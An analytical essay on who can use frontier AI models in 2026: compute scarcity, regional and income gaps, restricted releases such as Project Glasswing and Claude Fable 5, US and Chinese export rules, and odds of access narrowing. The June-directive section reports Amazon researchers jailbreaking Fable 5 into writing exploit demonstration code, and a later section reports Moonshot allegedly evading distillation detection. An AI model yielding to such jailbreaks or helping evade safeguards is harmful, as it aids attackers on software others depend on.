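AI companies don't have enough computing power to give customers as much access to the best models as they want. The world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November study by Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Companies can respond by raising prices, limiting how much each customer may use, or answering more questions with smaller models.

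A customer who gets a small model may see most of the frontier's progress or almost none. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family scored 141.1 in August 2025, and its GPT-5.4 equivalent scored 146.3 the following March. That rise of 5 points was close to the main model's 6.5, although the small model was still about 11 months behind the frontier. Google's cheapest line barely improved, from 145.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026 to 145.19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July, while the frontier rose by 6 points. Free users limited to such a model would have gained almost nothing from that progress. Flash-Lite may have become faster or cheaper, which the index doesn't measure.

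Models with similar names can have very different scores. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.7, but GPT-5.5 Instant, from two weeks later, scores 143.6. A closed model had already passed Instant's score in March 2025. So a person who reads about GPT-5.5 in the news and then gets an answer from Instant is using AI about 13 months behind the frontier.

An update can also make a product worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 and 143.0 after an update in May, while OpenAI's o3 had raised the frontier to 147.1 in between. The June version scored 145.8, so any decline lasted about a month, and it may not be real because the intervals for all three versions overlap. Anthropic's problems with Claude Code are firmer evidence, because the company itself found the mistakes that caused them.

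Developers also retire models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. GPT-5 scored about 20 points higher, but some people were worse off with it because they had built their habits around GPT-4o or liked its manner.

According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4 has held first place on the ECI for much more than three months. A customer who can't use the leading model can therefore often switch to another company's equivalent soon.

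### Countries and incomes

Where someone lives affects whether they can switch to a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic have long excluded mainland China and Russia from their own services. The most restricted models are available in far fewer countries. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for giving organisations access to Mythos, it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

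Income affects who can use a service even where it is available. A $20 monthly subscription costs two hours' pay for someone who earns $10 an hour, and ten days' income for someone who lives on $2 a day. If prices fell threefold each year and the company passed on the whole saving, the same capability would cost $2.22 a month after two years, which is still more than a day's income for the poorer person.

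In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 21% of those in North America reported no major difficulty using open-weight models, compared with 5% in South Asia and 4% in South America.

| Difficulty | North America | South Asia | South America | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High computing costs | 26% | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 27% | 39% | 28% | 26% |
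| Lack of specialised support | 16% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 15% | 22% | 17% | 17% |

Developers in North America were nearly as likely to complain about cost as those in the poorer regions. The regions differed more on problems such as finding expert help, which a cheaper or better model doesn't fix. The samples are small, with 147 developers in South America, and exclude people who couldn't get started at all. Still, only one developer in six said the models weren't good enough, which suggests that many users would gain more from easier installation and better support than from the next few months of progress.

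Small models can already reach people whom the large services don't. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, without needing a signal or a subscription.

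## Documented cases of restricted models

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all limited who could use the best models. Those models run on their developers' machines, whereas nobody can remotely switch off a model stored on a farmer's phone.

Years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Selected research partners could study the larger versions. OpenAI published one intermediate size in May, another in August, and the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size.

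### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, could use it. The members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, along with roughly 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

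Anthropic restricted the model because it was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Someone who finds such a flaw can fix it or exploit it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and wanted defenders to have some time with the model first.

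By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slow part. That day Anthropic added the 150 or so new organisations, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

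In the same 2 June post, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. It also wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet produced. One week later it released a version to the public, much sooner than a reader of the post would have expected.

### One model sold as two products

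The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing members. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model. They differ in Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model by distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

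Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers passed questions to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The restriction affected users very unevenly. A novelist might never trigger a classifier, but Opus 4.8 would have answered most of a biologist's questions about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) left Fable 5 out of a genomics comparison because it refused most of the questions.

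A user who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 loses about five ECI points, or four months of progress at the usual pace. The loss can be much greater in security work. In OpenAI's comparison, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 40% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack.

### The June directive

Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from both models on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners and can apply to a company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check customers'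 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government worried that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards with cleverly written requests. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

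If those tests were sound, the directive kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an outside expert gave it some support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Officials may have had other evidence, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of their concern.

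Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the government. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. It is hard to know how much the dispute influenced the directive, but it can't fully explain it, because the administration asked OpenAI to restrict a model two weeks later.

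On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Glasswing's foreign members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government testing. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The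 classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restored Fable 5 is slightly less useful to some programmers than it was before.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order on the review of powerful models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

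The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Participating developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

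The 30-day period in the order ends when trusted partners get the model, although news reports often described it as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long only those partners may have access, so a developer could follow the arrangement exactly and still delay public release for months.

The order also states that its section on releases doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. That limit didn't protect Fable 5, because the directive relied on export controls. A developer can therefore go through voluntary review and still face a compulsory order under another law.

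Parts of the order would widen access. Few rural hospitals, community banks or local utilities could have got into Glasswing by lobbying Anthropic, but the order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help them obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned for some American organisations, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and said that only a small group of partners could use it for now. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had requested this and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. ABC News reported roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had publicly named.

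The worry was again hacking. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and it stayed below the company's highest risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools.

OpenAI held back two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, at the same time. When it released all three on 9 July, even people with free accounts could use Terra in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Terra's ECI score is 158.9, less than four points below Fable 5's, so the preview had also delayed a large improvement for free users.

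OpenAI spent the 13 days testing its safeguards with partners and outside experts. The released version of Sol blocks about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier models. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some harmless requests too, so it lets users retry those with a less capable model.

### How long people waited

| Restriction | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
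| Full GPT-2 withheld from the public | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| Mythos-class models for selected partners only | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Mythos 5 offline for selected US organisations | 12 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 14 |
| Fable 5 offline for everyone | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 for approved customers only | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |

At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier rises about 2.4 points in 63 days and half a point in 13 days. Someone who didn't try Fable 5 during its first three days had to wait 85 days after Mythos Preview.

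The public may have missed less than these figures suggest, because other companies kept releasing models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and scored 161.7 on the ECI, less than a point below Fable 5. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Fable 5's score is a reasonable guide to the capability Glasswing's members had in April. By this measure, people who could afford GPT-5.5 Pro were clearly behind Glasswing's members for only 16 days.

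The gap between restricted and public models was larger in programming. In OpenAI's comparison, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, while the standard GPT-5.5 scored 59.4%. Opus 4.8 raised the best public score to 69.2% in late May, but no model in the comparison matched Mythos Preview until Fable 5, which scored 80%.

Between 26 June and 1 July, the public could not use Fable 5 or Sol. The best widely available model on the index was again GPT-5.5 Pro, which was two months old.

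Public records can omit these waits. Epoch AI's table lists Sol's release date as 9 July, the day of the general release. Researchers who use the table to measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier will therefore miss the 13 days when about 20 organisations already had Sol.

### Who can use what in late 2026

Anthropic still sells one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.2 is for vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic now has a verification programme for each group. Security teams can also apply for fuller cyber abilities on two less expensive models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the restrictions no longer apply only to its top model.

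For most work, the public model, Fable 5.2, is almost as good as the restricted one, Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The public loses advanced help with hacking and some biology. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1% at designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Anthropic lists no Fable 5.2 results for either test, so ordinary customers can't tell how much help they are losing.

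OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Trusted Access for Cyber. As of July, verified users could get more help with analysing malicious software and confirming that a suspected flaw was real. Individuals could apply as well as organisations, but they had to start logging in with a hardware security key by 1 September to keep access to the most capable cyber models. OpenAI was also tightening access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions", so an honest security researcher in one of those jurisdictions might not qualify.

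Customers who pass the vetting for Anthropic's Mythos models must normally also let Anthropic store what they send to the models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic is preparing a version of this monitoring that runs on the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some security customers who were already exempt from storage remain exempt. Other organisations that can't let a supplier keep their data may have to do without the models.

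### Models that only staff could use

Outsiders at least learn that a model exists when it gets a restricted release. Before that, the company's own staff may have been using it for weeks or months. *How useful is the information you get*, an article by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several known delays. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI also kept its work on o1 secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when an early version known as Q* already existed. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview a month after its staff began using the model.

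These gaps measure different things. OpenAI spent six of GPT-4's seven months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Q* was an early version of o1, so employees may not have had anything as good as the finished product for the full ten months. The Mythos figure is more useful because it starts when Anthropic's staff began using the model. Adding that month to the 63 days suggests that they had a model of this class about three months before the public did.

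AI companies seem to normally use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as further apparent examples. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, its researchers generated more than twice as many tokens per person each day as they ever had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI has also described how its staff made limited, monitored use of a model that disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős, about two months after announcing that result.

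Outsiders learn about restricted models mainly when a company chooses to tell them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Californian law requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies what a company must tell the public, so no one can calculate the industry's average gap between restricted and public models.

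Buck and Anders guess that working at a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is an estimate of insiders' extra knowledge, not of how much better their models are. They think competition has forced companies to release models sooner, so the gap may shrink in the near term. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* were less optimistic about public access to models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release.

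### Do the restrictions do more good than harm?

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders needed a head start, and they used it to find thousands of flaws. But the head start was short. By 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI had a model that was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI also restricted that model's hacking abilities, but a less careful developer might not have.

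The head start also reached very few defenders. Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access in early June, at most one in 500 of that number. A hospital outside the programme benefited only if a member fixed software the hospital used.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access. A security firm that gets in can find flaws and build products that its rivals can't match, so an AI company's safety decisions also affect which firms win business. Axios adds that selective access lets the AI companies earn money from their models' most dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from most attackers. The security reasons may still be valid, but the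 commercial motives are a good reason to want someone outside the companies to check who gets access.

OpenAI objected on different grounds, arguing that blocking too much is itself a security risk. If a safeguard stops a company from testing its own systems, attackers can still use other tools, including open-weight models that nobody can restrict. This argument is strongest for routine tasks that many models can already do. It is weaker for abilities that only one or two models have, because restricting those models can keep the abilities from attackers.

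Objections to how the government acted were more widely shared. OpenAI complied with the government's request but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the standard behind the directive to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

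Stamos also thought the directive was self-defeating. He told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China in AI, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". The open-weight model Kimi K2.7 supports his argument, because it could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report and no American order could take it offline. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic. He thought Amodei had alarmed Washington in April by more or less describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, though he accepted there was "some truth" in the warning.

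The directive treated all foreign customers the same, whether they were a German hospital, a Japanese bank or a Chinese army laboratory. Any organisation outside the United States that depends on a single American model therefore now has good reason to keep an alternative ready.

### What so few cases can't establish

These restrictions ended quickly, but there were only four of them in 2026. If a quarter of all such restrictions lasted for years, four in a row would still end quickly about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests because the cases weren't independent. All four concerned hacking and fell within about three months, and two came from the same directive.

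The public got Mythos's general abilities after 63 days, but eight months after Mythos Preview, unverified users still can't use the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's best model. Counting only restrictions that have ended therefore makes the typical wait look shorter than it is.

The 2026 cases also can't show how often companies or governments restrict models. Epoch AI's table lists more than 50 models released between January and early August 2026. US government actions delayed or interrupted four of them (Fable 5, Sol, Terra and Luna), including two of the strongest models in the world. People who were happy with a mid-range model faced much less risk of interruption than people who needed the best.

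GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. These companies sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all, so some users abroad were already waiting longer before Washington intervened. The paper can't cover models that a company trained and used but never announced.

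## What would have to happen for only a narrow group to benefit

In 2026, a few hundred organisations and the AI companies' own staff had better models than everyone else for weeks at a time. Anyone whose plans depend on future models needs to know whether such a gap could last for years. The claim that "only an elite will get the good AI" doesn't specify a group, capability or period, so it is as hard to test as "this is the worst AI you will ever use".

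A testable version is that throughout 2028 and 2029, only AI companies' staff and organisations approved by those companies or a government will be able to use any model better than Claude Fable 5.2. Everyone else would be limited to models no better than those of late 2026. This is a much stronger claim than saying that insiders will have better models than the public. If the insiders' best model scored 216 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the public's best scored 200, the gap would be large, but the claim would be false because the public would have a model better than Claude Fable 5.2.

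Four conditions must all hold. Whoever builds a better model has to withhold it or charge more than ordinary users can pay. Every other company able to build one has to do the same, unless somebody stops it. Open-weight models have to remain no better than Fable 5.2. All of this has to last until the end of 2029. If nobody could build a better model, insiders would have nothing better than the public has, and the claim would again be false.

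### Reasons to withhold a model, and reasons to sell it

The best reason for a company to keep a model to itself may be to use it for AI research. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers whether companies may use some highly advanced systems only internally, and notes that outsiders know little about such use. A company can copy the weights almost for free, so its own researchers can use a model that it also sells. But a chip running the model for customers can't run experiments at the same time, and selling a model that speeds up AI research also helps rivals. If AI research could sustain its own acceleration, a chip might be worth more to the company for research than any customer would pay to use it.

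Fear of misuse led to the 2026 restrictions, but companies rarely have to withhold a whole model to prevent it. Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public because it blocked or redirected the requests it was worried about.

Companies also fear that rivals will copy their models through distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his claim that Moonshot switched between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot announced K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

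A developer can defend a model against copying by withholding it or by detecting the copiers. Better detection makes it safer to sell a model to the public, but it also makes it harder for open-weight developers to keep up.

The main reason to sell the best models widely is money. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year. If one of them earned half of that and decided to serve only 200 approved organisations, roughly the number that had access to Mythos in June, each would have to pay $250 million a year to replace the lost income. A large bank might pay that, but a water company wouldn't. The developer could keep selling older models to everyone else, but those customers would leave as rivals' products improved.

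Investors would probably object as well, since sales help pay for the next generation of chips. Axios noted in June that both companies were thinking about selling shares to the public, and Anthropic sold shares in November. Holding back a company's best model is also risky, because the lead on the ECI changes hands so often. After six months, customers might already be able to buy something better.

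Very high prices seem less likely than secrecy to exclude people. A company can charge some customers extra for speed or longer work and still sell the same model cheaply to others. The exception is work in which customers compete directly, such as financial trading. A trading firm might pay a great deal to be a model's only user, and a developer might earn more by using the model to trade than by selling it.

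### Would every rival hold back?

If Anthropic withheld a model for two years, the public would lose little as long as OpenAI or Google sold an equivalent. The more companies withhold their models, the more a company gains by selling, because it can take their customers. A voluntary agreement to withhold models would therefore need a way to detect and punish any company that broke it.

A government could restrict the better models to a narrow group. In late June, the US government was deciding who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, objected that officials were doing this "company by company", without any law or oversight, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The episode showed that the government could restrict two leading companies without new legislation.

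Even so, people could still buy GPT-5.5 Pro and other recent models. For the claim about 2028 and 2029 to come true, Washington would have to restrict every American model better than Fable 5.2, including Google's, for years. It gave up one legal tool for doing this when a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 cancelled an export-control category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government could still use other powers, as it did in June, but an order to American companies wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights.

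### Chips for Chinese developers

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. US rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, but the companies have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used such chips in Thailand. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule describes it as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

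Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule has not yet had its full effect.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The H200 has the same rating, so the 64 H200s that Mehta and colleagues used to improve a Kimi model would use only a twelfth of the allowance. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for that kind of further training, as long as the data centre had few other Chinese customers. Training a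 frontier model from scratch would be much harder.

Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed sources who say the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. If each new model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out, releasing every six months means the lag grows to 10 months before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With yearly releases, it grows to 16 months and averages 10. The yearly figures assume Moonshot's models would be no further behind at launch, which is optimistic for a company with less compute.

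Other developers could fill the gap. If two companies each released a model once a year, six months apart, the average lag would return to seven months. But the chip rule affects all Chinese developers, so they may all slow down together.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it has already been delayed. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, more efficient models can partly make up for scarce chips, and they would also be cheaper for users to run.

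The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is more pessimistic about the combined pressure from Washington and American AI companies. So far, though, the specific reports describe delays of months. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so for the claim to hold until the end of 2029, open-weight models would have to fall more than three years behind the frontier. Even if they were two years behind, they would match Fable 5.2 in late 2028.

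The rule may also help people who run open-weight models elsewhere. Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in a few weeks, to $7.19 an hour, though the rule may not be the only cause.

Some users could lose access to Chinese models even if developers keep publishing them. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). An American contractor might then need an American open-weight model, and in early December the best of those was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

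### Will Beijing keep allowing open weights?

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had discussed possible restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered both open and closed models. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had gone further, proposing to bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them inside China.

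The draft rules that followed in October are much milder. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by China's commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of them.

In Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency that China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find security flaws. A company that wanted to publish a controlled technology as open source would get an automatic licence almost immediately. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without an export licence, and could run small models on their own devices. Installing a restricted large model on a foreign customer's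 machines would count as an export.

China's proposed export controls would focus on the strongest AI systems, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the rules would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classifies as "core data". According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cited in the same article, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish open models.

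As drafted, these rules wouldn't stop open-weight releases, but they would give officials a register of what companies want to export and a licence they could later make harder to get. Models already published would be exempt, so a future crackdown would mainly stop open-weight models from improving.

Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against security. Open models win Chinese companies attention, investors and staff, and they undercut expensive American products. Chip shortages are another reason to publish model weights, because a company that struggles to serve its users while training its next model can let others run the current one for them. The American chip rule could therefore make some Chinese companies more eager to publish their weights, even as it delays their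 models.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing restrict open models, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He finds it more plausible that officials will act once these models can seriously threaten Chinese computer systems. If so, the risk of a crackdown will grow as the models get better at hacking, and people who want an open alternative to Mythos may be the first to be harmed.

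### The chance of all four together

If each of the four conditions has a 40% chance of holding and none affects the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

One event could satisfy several conditions at once. For instance, if criminals used an AI model to shut down hospitals in several countries, Washington might restrict every new American model while Beijing stopped the release of weights. Suppose such an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would give each of the first three conditions (withholding, rivals holding back and open-weight models failing to catch up) a 90% chance. To keep each of them at 40% overall, the chance without the event must be 27.5%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.4. The chance that all three hold is then

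0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.275³ = 0.162

If the restrictions still have a 40% chance of lasting, independent of the event, the overall chance is 6.5%. If the event also makes them 90% likely to last, and they are again 27.5% likely to last without it, the overall chance is 13.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of the event.

| Chance of the shared event | All four hold, if duration is independent | All four hold, if the event also affects duration |
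|---|---|---|
| No shared event | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| 30% | 8.9% | 19.8% |

Each condition has a 40% chance in every row, so the increase comes entirely from the conditions tending to hold together. The numbers only illustrate that effect and are not a forecast. If each condition had a 60% chance instead, even the first row would rise to 13%.

Keeping the arrangement in place for two years may be the hardest condition to meet. If there were a 5% chance each month that some company or government would break it, it would have a 29% chance of lasting two years. At 10% a month, the chance would fall to 8%. The June directive kept Fable 5 offline for just 19 days, and many security experts opposed it. Restrictions that followed a disaster would probably have more public support and last longer.

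Some of the conditions conflict, which makes the outcome less likely. Safeguards against copying slow down open-weight developers, but they also give the leading companies less reason to withhold their models. Theft is another obstacle to keeping the benefits within a narrow group. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage among the ways that capabilities spread, though someone who stole a model wouldn't necessarily share it with the public.

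### Delays, blocked uses and less compute

Under total exclusion, almost everyone would lose, including foreign governments and companies that had built their plans around better models. People can also lose a lot under milder forms of narrow access, which don't require all four conditions. Some of these forms already exist.

A delay hurts small security firms and others whose competitors got the model earlier, but a pupil who gets a better tutor three months late loses little. Foreign customers may have to wait longer than American ones, as Glasswing's foreign members did.

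Blocking some uses severely affects a small number of people, such as biologists outside approved institutions. Independent safety researchers have a particular problem because they need to examine the behaviour that companies try to block, and they can't test models that only staff can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often fix a public model after outsiders find problems with it. Outsiders can't examine a model that stays inside the company, so its users also lose a source of improvements.

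A narrow group could also benefit if everyone had the same model but some people could use far more of it. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. Ten thousand $20 monthly subscriptions would cost $200,000 a month. Small firms, university researchers and people in poorer countries would lose most on work where extra compute improves the result, such as some mathematics.

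Access seems most likely to stay unequal through companies selling compute at the market price, because this requires no secrecy, government order or agreement between rivals.

Other countries may also find it harder to run models themselves. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. A Brazilian company that wants to host an open-weight model may therefore face a licence requirement that an American competitor in Brazil avoids. In its draft, China promises easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A country's choice of models could come to depend partly on whether it is closer to the United States or China.

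### Signs that access is narrowing

Many of the warning signs are public. The thresholds in this table are rules of thumb, chosen to mark conditions clearly worse than those in 2026.

| Sign | What someone planning on future models can do |
|---|---|
| Approved customers have a much better model for more than six months before the public gets an equivalent | Plan around models already on sale, and apply early for any access programme |
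| Two leading companies restrict their best general models at the same time, with no third company selling an equivalent | Keep work portable, and test a second supplier before needing it |
| The best open-weight models fall more than a year behind the frontier | Keep a copy of the best one that does the job, with its licence, and check who could host it |
| China stops granting automatic licences for open-source releases, or a major Chinese developer offers its best model only through an API | Download the existing weights, and test models from developers in other countries |
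| American or other authorities restrict the use of Chinese models | Check contracts, and cost a move to another open-weight model |
| The service refuses more requests or passes them to weaker models | Record which model answers, and ask for an exemption for legitimate work |
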